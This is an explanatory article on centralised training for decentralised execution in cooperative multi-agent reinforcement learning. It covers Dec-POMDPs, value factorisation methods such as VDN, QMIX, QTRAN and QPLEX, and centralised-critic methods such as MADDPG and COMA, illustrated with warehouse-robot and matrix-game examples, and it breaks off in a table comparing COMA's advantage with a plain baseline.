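# Centralised training with shared objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its assumption of control over every agent's learning

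## What is cooperative multi-agent learning, and what is centralised about the training?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may steer robots in a warehouse, play the characters in a video game or route packets through a network. In the cooperative case, they all receive the same reward, a single number that scores the team's performance, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Most cooperative methods train the whole team together, using information that the agents will not have once they are deployed. This is called centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE), and it addresses problems that do not arise when there is only one learner.

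### Learning with one agent

In ordinary reinforcement learning one agent finds itself in a state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r along with the next state s′. Its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

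Many methods work through the action value Q(s, a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that had the right values for the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

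The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just received. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high returns followed them. Q-learning provably converges to the right values when a single agent sees the full state and explores enough, but the proof no longer applies when a second agent is also learning.

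### A team whose members see different things

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Picture two robots that fetch boxes in a small warehouse. Each works in its own aisle, and its camera shows that aisle only. A corridor just wide enough for one robot links both aisles to a packing station. In the definition that Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives, the model has these parts:

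- A set of n agents. Here n = 2.
- A set of states, with a probability for each of being the starting state. A state records where both robots stand, what they carry and which shelves hold an ordered box. Neither robot sees all of it.
- A set of actions for each agent. Each robot can move in four directions, handle a box or wait, which makes six. The actions that all agents take at one moment form the joint action **a**.
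- A transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into s′. If both robots drive into the corridor at once, they will probably block each other.
- A reward function R(s, **a**), one number for the whole team. Both robots get 1 when either of them delivers a box, and 0 otherwise.
- A set of observations for each agent, here the possible camera images of its own aisle.
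- An observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to. It covers faults too, such as a camera that sometimes misses a box.
- A horizon H, the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor γ. Usually one of the two is enough.

The designer chooses the reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes two options for warehouse robots, a collective reward or an individual reward for each order a robot completes itself. The problem is a Dec-POMDP only if the reward is collective.

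A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. A local policy takes the agent's history as input, meaning its own observations so far and usually its own past actions, because the latest observation alone is often not enough. Suppose a robot carries one box out of its aisle while a second ordered box is still on the shelf. In the corridor its camera shows only bare walls, as it would if the shelf were empty, so the robot has to remember the second box to know that it should come back. The history also holds clues about the teammate. A robot that found the corridor blocked three steps ago can infer roughly where the other robot is now.

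Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise matched agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. The agents needed memory for high returns in only 43% of the scenarios. The test used two standard algorithms, and better ones might benefit more from memory in the rest. Still, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a method can handle the hard part of a Dec-POMDP.

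Partial views cause a second problem that memory doesn't solve. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that the agents have no common signal on which to base their actions. Each robot knows only what it saw and did itself, and must coordinate with a teammate whose history it can't read.

### How hard the problem is to solve exactly

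The number of candidate solutions grows quickly with the number of steps, even if each of the two robots has only two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, a robot can face seven observation histories (one before it has seen anything, two after one observation, and four after two). A deterministic policy assigns an action to each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies per robot and 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, there are 31 histories, about two billion policies per robot and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

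Better search methods help only to a limited extent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (whose results date from the early 2000s) that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time, and in the worst case any algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time. With a single agent, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent sees the full state, while exact methods take exponential time if it has only a partial view.

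The proof shows that the extra difficulty comes from having to make each agent's answer fit whatever the other would say in any situation the other might be in. Bernstein and colleagues start with the problem of whether a large grid can be covered with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. They turn this into a task for two agents. The environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its own position without seeing the other's. The team loses a point if the two answers could not both belong to one valid covering, for instance if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies contain the same complete, valid covering. Deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists therefore means solving the tiling problem, on a grid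 that can be exponentially larger than the description of the task.

Practical methods find approximate solutions. According to Amato, no known multi-agent learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best joint policy under partial observability.

### Who sees what, and when

Training and acting are separate, and information can be freely available during one but not the other. For example, the training algorithm needs the reward to improve the policies, but a finished policy runs without it. Amato sorts the field into three arrangements by what information is available during training and acting.

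| Arrangement | What the training algorithm sees | What each agent's action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the shared reward | All agents' histories, through a central controller |
| Centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) | The same, and possibly the true state | The agent's own history |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's history, action and observation, and the shared reward | The agent's own history |

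In the warehouse, the first arrangement is a computer with a permanent radio link to both robots, which reads their cameras and steers them. Under CTDE, the robots practise first, normally in a simulator, where the training program can use information from both aisles and the simulator's record of where every box is. Afterwards, each robot acts using only its own policy and camera. The third arrangement is the only option if there is no practice phase and the robots must learn on the job, each from what it sees and from the team's score. Its usual form is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment.

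A single central controller turns the team into one agent to which ordinary methods apply, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has k actions, the controller must choose among kⁿ combinations. Three robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions, which Albrecht and colleagues already consider too many for most standard single-agent algorithms to handle easily. Ten robots have about 60 million, and a warehouse with a hundred robots has about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, although each robot still has only six actions. The number of joint observations grows in the same way.

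The effect shows up even with two agents. Albrecht and colleagues put two of them in an 11-by-11 grid with two items to collect, one of which needed both agents at once, and compared a central Q-learner with a pair of independent ones over 50 training runs. Both approaches ended at the optimal joint policy, which takes 13 steps. The independent learners got there sooner, because each had six actions to explore in every state where the central learner had 36. (Both agents could see the whole grid, so the comparison leaves partial views aside.)

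A controller can avoid this explosion by choosing the actions one agent at a time, taking the earlier choices into account, so that it considers only k × n options. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, directs all its units from one central agent and picks its actions in sequence like this. But because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the agents still need a central controller or a way to communicate while they act, and search-and-rescue robots or cars in city traffic may have neither.

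A centrally trained controller can be distributed among the agents if every agent sees the full state. Each agent then carries a copy of the central policy, computes the joint action and performs its own part. But a robot that sees only its own aisle can't run the copy, because it is missing half of the input.

### A moving environment and a shared score

Independent learning avoids the explosion of joint actions and needs no communication, but it has troubles of its own. One of them is non-stationarity: from the point of view of any one agent, the environment keeps changing because the other agents keep learning. Albrecht and colleagues express this through the transition probabilities that agent i experiences,

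Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) ∝ Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, the sum runs over every combination of them, and the product gives the probability of each combination under the others' policies πⱼ. The true transition function T never changes. The policies πⱼ do, and so Tᵢ changes with them.

Early in training, for example, the second robot wanders at random and seldom enters the corridor, so the first robot learns that driving in is nearly always safe. Then the second robot learns to make deliveries and starts using the corridor all the time, which makes the first robot's estimate wrong even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. The first robot learns to wait, which changes what is best for the second, and each may keep adjusting to the other for a long time. Independent Q-learning can fail to converge for this reason, although it often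 performs well anyway. The conditions under which it does converge are still an open question.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. A single agent faces it because a reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible. When agents share a reward, the problem also includes working out whose action earned it. If one robot delivers a box while the other spins on the spot, both receive 1, and the second robot, if it learns independently, will raise the value it assigns to spinning. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) report such spurious rewards in teams trained on one joint reward. They also report what they call the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do the work and another learns to do little. Fully centralised approaches had both problems too, which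 suggests that merging the team into a single learner does not solve credit assignment.

These two problems are the main reasons to centralise training but not execution. A training algorithm that records the joint action can estimate its value directly. The chance of moving from s to s′ under a known joint action stays fixed however much the agents learn, so the algorithm can distinguish a change in a teammate's behaviour from a change in the warehouse. The value of a joint action still drifts somewhat, because it also depends on what every agent will do later. The algorithm can also examine how the team's score varies with one agent's action while the others' actions stay the same, which credit assignment requires. Some methods use this information to split a joint value into one part per agent, while others use a shared estimate of future reward to guide separate policies.

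### From planning to learning

The idea is older than its use in learning. Amato traces it to studies of team decision making from 1955 onwards, which derive a solution for the whole team and then assign each member a part. It has been part of the study of Dec-POMDPs since the model was introduced. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". In the procedure Oliehoek and colleagues describe, a planner that has the entire model computes the joint policy offline, then distributes it to the agents, who only carry it out. During execution, each agent knows only the joint policy and its own history of actions and observations.

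Planning of this kind needs the full model, including every transition probability. Reinforcement learning does not, but the early learning methods for Dec-POMDPs assumed that agents learn under the same conditions in which they will later act. Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) dropped that assumption in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning*. Their agents rehearse with information that they will not have when they act, and learn policies that do not explicitly rely on it. In their experiments, the extra information could speed up learning, and the agents came close to optimal performance on many benchmark problems of the time. The method found better policies for most problems than an existing approximate planner that also worked without a prior model, although its way of storing policies scaled less well.

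CTDE has since become the most common approach to cooperative multi-agent learning, but as far as Amato knows, it has never been formally defined. Amato counts as centralised any information or coordination during learning that the agents will not have when they act, such as the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate. Under this broad reading, parameter sharing, in which several agents use one set of network weights, is a form of CTDE because the agents must pool their experience to train the weights. A team whose members learn separately but agree beforehand on the seeds of their random number generators is a borderline case.

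## How can one team score be split into a value for each agent?

A training program that records every agent's history and action can estimate a joint action value Q(**h**, **a**), where **h** is all the agents' histories and **a** is all their actions. But a robot that sees only its own aisle can't use this estimate to choose an action, because it doesn't have the other agents' histories. The estimate is hard to use even during training, because every Q-learning update needs the maximum over all joint actions, and a large team has too many to search.

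Value factorisation deals with both difficulties by building the joint value from one smaller function per agent, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which takes only agent i's own history and action. During training, a formula combines these functions into an estimate of the joint value, here called Qₜₒₜ, and the training program corrects that estimate using the team's reward. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX* that each Qᵢ is strictly a utility and not a value, because only the combination estimates a return.

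### When separate choices make the best joint choice

The split is useful only if the agents, each maximising its own function, arrive at the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition individual-global-max (IGM) and defined it formally:

argmax Q(**h**, **a**) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Argmax stands for the action, or joint action, with the highest value. If the condition holds, ten warehouse robots can find the best of their roughly 60 million joint actions by comparing six values each.

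IGM requires only that the functions Qᵢ pick out the best joint action. They may be wrong about how much each joint action is worth and about the order of the inferior ones. Suitable functions exist for any single joint history with one best joint action, because each agent's function can assign 1 to its part of that joint action and 0 to everything else. Partial views make the problem harder, because robot 1 may have the same history h₁ in many situations that differ in what robot 2 has seen, and Q₁ has to rank robot 1's actions identically in all of them. Son and colleagues call a task factorisable if suitable functions exist for every joint history.

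A method can also satisfy IGM for its own estimate Qₜₒₜ while that estimate ranks the joint actions wrongly, in which case the agents coordinate on a poor joint action.

### Adding the values up

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the simplest formula:

Qₜₒₜ(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

A sum is largest when each term is largest, so IGM holds for Qₜₒₜ automatically. Each agent has a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier observations from step to step. Training reduces the squared difference between the sum and a target y:

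loss = ( y − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) )², with y = r + γ Σ max Qᵢ⁻(hᵢ′, aᵢ′)

The minus sign marks an older copy of the networks, which the training program updates only occasionally to keep the target steady. The program needs stored past episodes that record every agent's observations and actions and the shared reward, but not the true state.

The sum also helps with credit assignment. Suppose that robot 2 spun in place in five recorded steps and waited in five others, and that robot 1 happened to deliver a box during four of the spins and one of the waits. Leaving later rewards aside, if robot 2 learned independently from these ten steps, it would value spinning at 0.8 and waiting at 0.2. The sum can match all ten rewards exactly if Q₁ assigns 1 to delivering and 0 to everything else. No reward is then left for Q₂ to account for, so spinning and waiting get the same value. Sunehag and colleagues report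 that teams trained this way avoided spurious rewards and lazy agents.

### A game that a sum cannot fit

Son and colleagues devised a one-step game in which the sum fails. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
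| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

A could be lifting a heavy shelf, which works if both robots lift, but something breaks if only one does. The best joint action is (A, A).

Suppose the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, and the training program looks for the sum Q₁ + Q₂ with the smallest squared error. The best fit for any cell is its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. Row A averages −5.33, rows B and C average −4, and the columns are the same. The overall mean is −4.44. This gives

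- (A, A): −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 ≈ −6.2
- one agent plays A: −5.33 − 4 + 4.44 ≈ −4.9
- neither plays A: −4 − 4 + 4.44 ≈ −3.6

Both agents therefore avoid A, and the team earns 0 instead of a possible 8. In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained VDN on this game and obtained the same −6.2 and −4.9.

In effect, the sum rates each action by its average result against whatever the teammate did in the data, and A does badly against a teammate that acts at random. Different data could change which action rates highest. If each agent plays A with probability p, independently of the other, A averages 8p − 12(1 − p) and B averages −12p, so A has the higher average when p exceeds 3/8. Uniform play, with p = 1/3, falls just short. Ordinary training then lowers p further, because agents that have begun to prefer B or C play A less often.

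### Mixing the values with a network

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network:

Qₜₒₜ(**h**, s, **a**) = fₛ( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ), with ∂Qₜₒₜ/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The inequality means that Qₜₒₜ is monotonic, so it never falls when one agent's value rises. This is enough for IGM, since each agent can maximise its own Qᵢ without lowering the total. QMIX enforces the inequality by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the true state s and output those weights, so the formula can change with the state. If s went directly into the mixing network alongside the agents' values, the non-negative weights would force Qₜₒₜ to rise with every number in the state description, which would make no sense for a robot's position, for example.

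A training step for the two warehouse robots goes roughly as follows, using invented numbers and, for simplicity, a mixing network with a single layer.

1. The training program draws a recorded step from its store. The record contains both robots' observations and actions, the true state before and after the step, and the shared reward, here 0.
2. Each robot's network processes that robot's own history and outputs six values, one per action. The program picks out the values of the actions the robots really took, say Q₁ = 0.4 and Q₂ = 0.3.
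3. The hypernetworks turn the state into weights of 0.5 and 1 and an offset of 0.1. The mixing network computes Qₜₒₜ = 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.
4. For the target, older copies of all the networks process the next step. The program takes each robot's highest value separately and mixes the two with weights from the next state. If the result is 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89.
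5. The estimate was 0.29 too low. The program adjusts all the current networks to shrink the error, and the correction that reaches each robot's network is proportional to its mixing weight. Robot 2's value gets twice the push that robot 1's does.

QMIX assigns credit in this last step. The hypernetworks learn from experience how to set the weights in each state. When training ends, the designer discards the mixing network, the hypernetworks, the older copies and the stored episodes. Each robot keeps only its own recurrent network, which runs without the state or any information from its teammate.

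QMIX requires more data than VDN because the store must also hold the true state at every step. A simulator can easily supply that state, but a real warehouse may not. The later paper *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an arrangement for settings with limited communication, in which the mixing network receives only the agents' action values and sends back gradients, which specify how each agent's network should change. The agents could then keep their observations private, but each would still have to apply the gradients it receives.

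The more flexible formula matters even in games where a sum gets the immediate choice right. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues designed a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses between two second rounds. In one, the team scores 7 whatever the agents do. In the other, it scores 8 if both play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN correctly ranked (B, B) first in this round but valued it at only 6.5, so the team chose the round worth 7. QMIX learned the right value, and the team scored 8.

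QMIX has trouble when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. If two robots reach opposite ends of the corridor together, each should enter if the other waits and wait if the other enters. A monotonic formula requires a fixed ranking of "enter" and "wait", but no such ranking is right in both cases. The shelf game has the same structure, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C. When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game, the method valued every joint action containing A at about −8 and the rest at about 0, so the team again failed to get the score of 8.

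Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute such failures to the squared error, which weights all joint actions equally. That explanation is incomplete for this matrix. A monotonic function that assigns 8 to (A, A) and −6 to the other eight cells makes the right choice and has a total squared error of 288. QMIX learned a function that assigns −8 and 0, which has an error of 320, so training settled on the worse fit. The explanation does hold for a harder version of the game, used by Wang and colleagues, in which (B, B) and (C, C) give a reward of 6. There, the best monotonic fit with the right choice has an error of 486, while a fit with the wrong choice can reach 344. Monotonic methods therefore need not fail when a game breaks their assumption. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise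 reports that they sometimes find the optimum in non-monotonic games.

### Weighting the errors

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic formula but changes which errors count. If the agents will only ever use the top of the ranking, the estimate for the best joint action should be accurate, and the others merely need to stay below it. The loss becomes

w(**h**, **a**) · ( y − Qₜₒₜ(**h**, s, **a**) )²

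where the weight w is 1 for joint actions that might be the best and a smaller constant α for the rest. The training program doesn't know the best joint action in advance, so it has to guess. In the optimistic version, w is 1 whenever Qₜₒₜ lies below the target, since an underestimated joint action could turn out to be the best. The central version gives full weight to the joint action that currently looks best and to any whose target exceeds that one's estimated value.

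Targets computed from a distorted Qₜₒₜ would also be distorted, so the method trains a second joint value network whose weights can be negative. It picks the next joint action with the agents' own functions and evaluates that action with the second network. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that for some α above 0 both weightings recover the best joint action, and that the idealised algorithm converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the program updates the value of every joint action exactly, so it doesn't cover robots with partial views.

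The second network has its own set of agent networks, and during training it needs the true state and every agent's history and action. It roughly doubles what the designer has to train, and it can make results worse. On one StarCraft II map, plain QMIX with extended exploration won some games, while both weighted versions won practically none. Changing the second network's design improved the result considerably.

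### Letting the sum differ from the true value

QTRAN, from Son and colleagues, goes back to the sum but no longer requires it to equal the joint value. One network learns the joint value Q without any restriction. A second learns a correction V that depends on the joint history but not on the actions. If **ā** is the joint action that the agents choose when each maximises its own Qᵢ, training pushes towards the condition

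Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + V(**h**) − Q(**h**, **a**) = 0 if **a** = **ā**, and ≥ 0 otherwise

The corrected sum must equal the true value for **ā**, the joint action the agents choose, and must be at least the true value for every other joint action. These conditions guarantee that no joint action has a higher true value than **ā**. Because **ā** has the largest corrected sum, any other joint action's true value is at most its own corrected sum, which is at most the corrected sum of **ā**, which equals the true value of **ā**.

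In the shelf game, where both agents see everything, V can be 0. Son and colleagues' agents learned values of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to exactly 8. When agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, their values add up to about 6.1, but the true score is −12. This error is harmless because 6.1 is still less than 8.

QTRAN's weakness is that it enforces IGM only through two penalty terms in its loss, which training has to make small, whereas VDN and QMIX satisfy IGM by construction. Son and colleagues found the condition on the other joint actions too loose in practice and proposed a second version that tightens it. QTRAN still did worst in Wang and colleagues' StarCraft II comparison. They suggest this is because the agents collect their own training data by following their individual values, which lead to poor data while the penalties are still large. Son and colleagues also present QTRAN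 as able to factorise any factorisable task, but Amato reads the proofs more narrowly, as showing that the method's solutions satisfy IGM, not that it can represent every function that does.

QTRAN doesn't need the true state, but it needs more access to the agents than VDN does. Its joint networks use the internal features that each agent's network computes from its history, so the training program must be able to read those features as well as every network's outputs.

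### Weights that depend on the joint action

Wang and colleagues wanted a formula that satisfies IGM by construction and still excludes nothing that IGM allows. QPLEX separates each agent's function into the value of its best action, Vᵢ = max Qᵢ, and an advantage Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. After rescaling both with joint information, the method combines them as

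Qₜₒₜ(**h**, **a**) = Σ [ Vᵢ(**h**) + λᵢ(**h**, **a**) · Aᵢ(**h**, aᵢ) ], with every λᵢ > 0

If every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are 0 and the total is Σ Vᵢ. Any other choice lowers the total. The agents therefore maximise the total by each choosing their own best action, whatever weights λᵢ the network sets.

The weights may depend on the whole joint action, which makes the shelf game easy to represent. Each agent can have V = 4, with an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. The total for (A, A) is then 8. If only agent 2 deviates from A, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both deviate, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. All nine cells fit exactly. A plain sum cannot fit them because agent 2's choice of B would have to lower the total by the same amount whether or not agent 1 also deviated.

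In the experiments of Son and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, uniformly random play on this game led to the following values:

| Combined estimate | Both play A (truth: 8) | One plays A (truth: −12) | Neither plays A (truth: 0) | What the team earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 0 |
| QMIX | −8.0 | −8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| QTRAN (sum of the agents' values) | 8.0 | 1.9 to 6.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 8 |
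| QPLEX | 8.0 | about −12 | 0.0 | 8 |

Weighted QMIX, which isn't in the table, found the best joint action in Wang and colleagues' harder version of the game. Its restricted estimate still can't reproduce the whole matrix, but its unrestricted second network can.

Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every set of functions that satisfies IGM if its networks are large enough. This requires a more complex network for the weights λᵢ, which takes the joint action and either the joint history or the state as input. Larger versions of this network learned the matrix game faster, but Wang and colleagues used a small one for StarCraft II because complex networks are harder to train efficiently.

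A method can also fail to find a solution that it is able to represent. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues tested several methods on a hunting task with eight agents, in which the team loses 2 points whenever one agent tries alone to catch prey that takes two agents to catch. The task resembles the shelf game spread over time and space. QMIX failed, and so did QPLEX, even though its formula is unrestricted. Both versions of weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN did.

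### Why the state can help in training without misleading the agents

QMIX, weighted QMIX and usually QPLEX feed the true state into the combining formula, although the agents will never see it. The resulting value might wrongly favour the joint action that would be best if the agents could see everything. For instance, driving into the corridor has a high value when the state shows that it is free, but it would be unsafe for a robot that can't see the corridor to drive in every time.

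*On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that the state introduces no additional bias in QMIX or QPLEX. Each robot chooses actions using its own Qᵢ, which depends only on its history. The state can change how strongly Qᵢ counts towards the total, but it can't reverse the robot's ranking of its actions because the weights are never negative. The state also supplements the agents' histories, which still enter the total through the functions Qᵢ. The proof does not extend to weighted QMIX, for which the question remains open under partial observability.

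The state can still limit what QPLEX represents. The proof that QPLEX covers all of IGM assumes weights that depend on the joint history, but the usual implementations give them only the state and the joint action. Suppose a second ordered box stands on robot 1's shelf in two runs, and the robot has seen it in the first but its camera missed it in the second. The true state is the same in both runs, so the weights are the same. The team's prospects differ, though, because the robot will come back for the box only in the first run. The robots' own functions can reflect what each of them remembers, but the weights can't depend on the combination of their memories. Marchesini and colleagues show that QPLEX as implemented therefore doesn't cover all of IGM.

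They also question how much the state contributes. When they replaced it with constant or random vectors, performance was in some cases as good or better, so part of the benefit that researchers attribute to the state may come from the larger network that processes it. Using the joint history would remove the theoretical limit, but that history grows with every step and every agent. Amato considers the best choice of extra information an open question.

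### What researchers use now

All five methods date from 2017 to 2021. According to Amato's survey of September 2026, VDN is now mainly a baseline, and newer methods often outperform QTRAN. Weighted QMIX beats QMIX on some tasks but is less widely used than QPLEX or MAPPO, a method that trains explicit policies with a shared critic. Amato counts QPLEX among the best-performing current CTDE methods. Research on QMIX's central restriction continues, for example in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025).

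## How does a shared critic train agents that will act alone?

In VDN and QMIX, agents choose their actions using the same functions that make up the team's value. Actor-critic methods use separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value. Each agent has an actor, an explicit policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) that gives the probability of each action based on the agent's own history. The critic is a learned estimate of future reward, used only to train the actors. Because agents act without it, the critic can take as input anything the training program can record, and the designer discards it when training ends.

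### One update, line by line

The actors learn by following the policy gradient. For agent i it is

∇J = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

J is the team's expected return, and E is an average over what happens when all agents follow their current policies. The term ∇ log πᵢ is the change to agent i's network that makes the action it just took more probable. Q(**h**, **a**), the value of the joint action after the joint history, sets the size of that change and is the only term that requires data from the other agents.

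In practice, the training program usually subtracts a baseline from Q, which gives the advantage A(**h**, **a**) = Q(**h**, **a**) − V(**h**). V(**h**) is the expected return before the agents choose their actions, so the advantage measures how much better the joint action was than usual. The critic then only has to learn V. The table uses invented numbers to show one step of Amato's version of this procedure for the two warehouse robots.

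| Step | What happens | Input from every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | Each robot draws an action from its own policy | None |
| 2. Record | The simulator carries out both actions and returns the shared reward, r = 0, and a new camera image for each robot | Actions and observations |
| 3. Evaluate | The critic computes V(**h**) = 0.5 before the step and V(**h**′) = 0.7 after it | Complete histories |
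| 4. Compare | δ = r + γV(**h**′) − V(**h**) = 0 + 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19 | The two values from step 3 |
| 5. Correct the critic | θ ← θ + βδ∇V(**h**) | Complete histories |
| 6. Correct the actors | ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + αγᵗδ∇ log πᵢ, for each robot i | Only δ; the rest is robot i's own history and action |

Here θ and ψᵢ are the weights of the critic and of robot i's actor, α and β are learning rates, and t is the step number. The advantage estimate δ is positive in this example, so both robots become more likely to repeat what they did.

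The actors learn from the pooled information only through δ. Suppose robot 1 waits at the mouth of the corridor while robot 2 drives through with a box. Robot 1 can't see this, but the critic has both robots' histories, and its estimate rises. Robot 1 therefore becomes more likely to wait when its own history is similar, and it can do so later without the critic. Amato stresses that a centralised critic should estimate the value of these separate policies, not what a central controller could achieve with the same information.

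### Following the slope of the joint value

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which suits continuous actions such as a robot's speed. Each actor μᵢ outputs one definite action, so there are no probabilities to raise or lower. The method instead uses the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to that action:

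∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Q(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The actor takes only its latest observation oᵢ, although Amato notes that it should take the history. The critic's input x contains all agents' observations and, if available, more information about the state. If the critic estimates that driving slightly faster would raise the return, given what the other robot is doing, training shifts the actor towards a higher speed.

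The critic learns from stored steps by shrinking the error

( Q(x, a₁, …, aₙ) − y )², with y = r + γQ⁻(x′, μ₁⁻(o₁′), …, μₙ⁻(oₙ′))

where the minus signs again mark older copies of the networks. To compute the target y, the training program has to run every agent's policy on that agent's next observation. Lowe and colleagues consider this a mild requirement in a simulator. They also tested a way around it, in which each agent learns a model of the others' policies from recorded behaviour. This worked as often as using the true policies, even though some of the models were rather inaccurate. It still requires the other agents' observations and actions, however.

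In one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move, and a listener can move but can't see which landmark is the target. Several standard single-agent methods failed when applied to each agent separately. The listener learned to ignore the messages and go to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the agents received no consistent signal, because a speaker that names the right colour is penalised whenever the listener goes the wrong way. A critic that receives both agents' actions can distinguish a bad message from a bad move. With MADDPG, which trains agents with such a critic, the listener reached the target 84% of the time.

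The original MADDPG method gives each agent its own critic and reward, so it also works for agents with conflicting goals. A team that shares one reward needs only one critic. According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

If the whole team learns from one δ, a robot that spun on the spot gets the same encouragement as the robot that delivered the box. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this with COMA, which computes a separate advantage for each agent:

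Aᵢ(**h**, **a**) = Q(**h**, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) · Q(**h**, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action aᵢ′ that agent i could have taken, while the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay as they were. This sum is the counterfactual baseline. (The original version gives the critic the true state in place of **h**.)

Suppose an agent picks actions X and Y half the time each and, with the other agents' actions held fixed, the joint action has a value of 10 with X and 4 with Y. The baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the advantage is +3 for X and −3 for Y.

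To see how this differs from subtracting V, suppose a teammate also has two equally likely actions. The values are 10 and 4 if the teammate makes the good choice, and 2 and −4 if it makes the poor one. V is the average of all four, which is 3.

| Teammate's choice | Agent's action | Joint value | Value minus V | COMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | X | 10 | +7 | +3 |
| Good | Y | 4 | +1 | −3 |
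| Poor | X | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Poor | Y | −4 | −7 | −3 |

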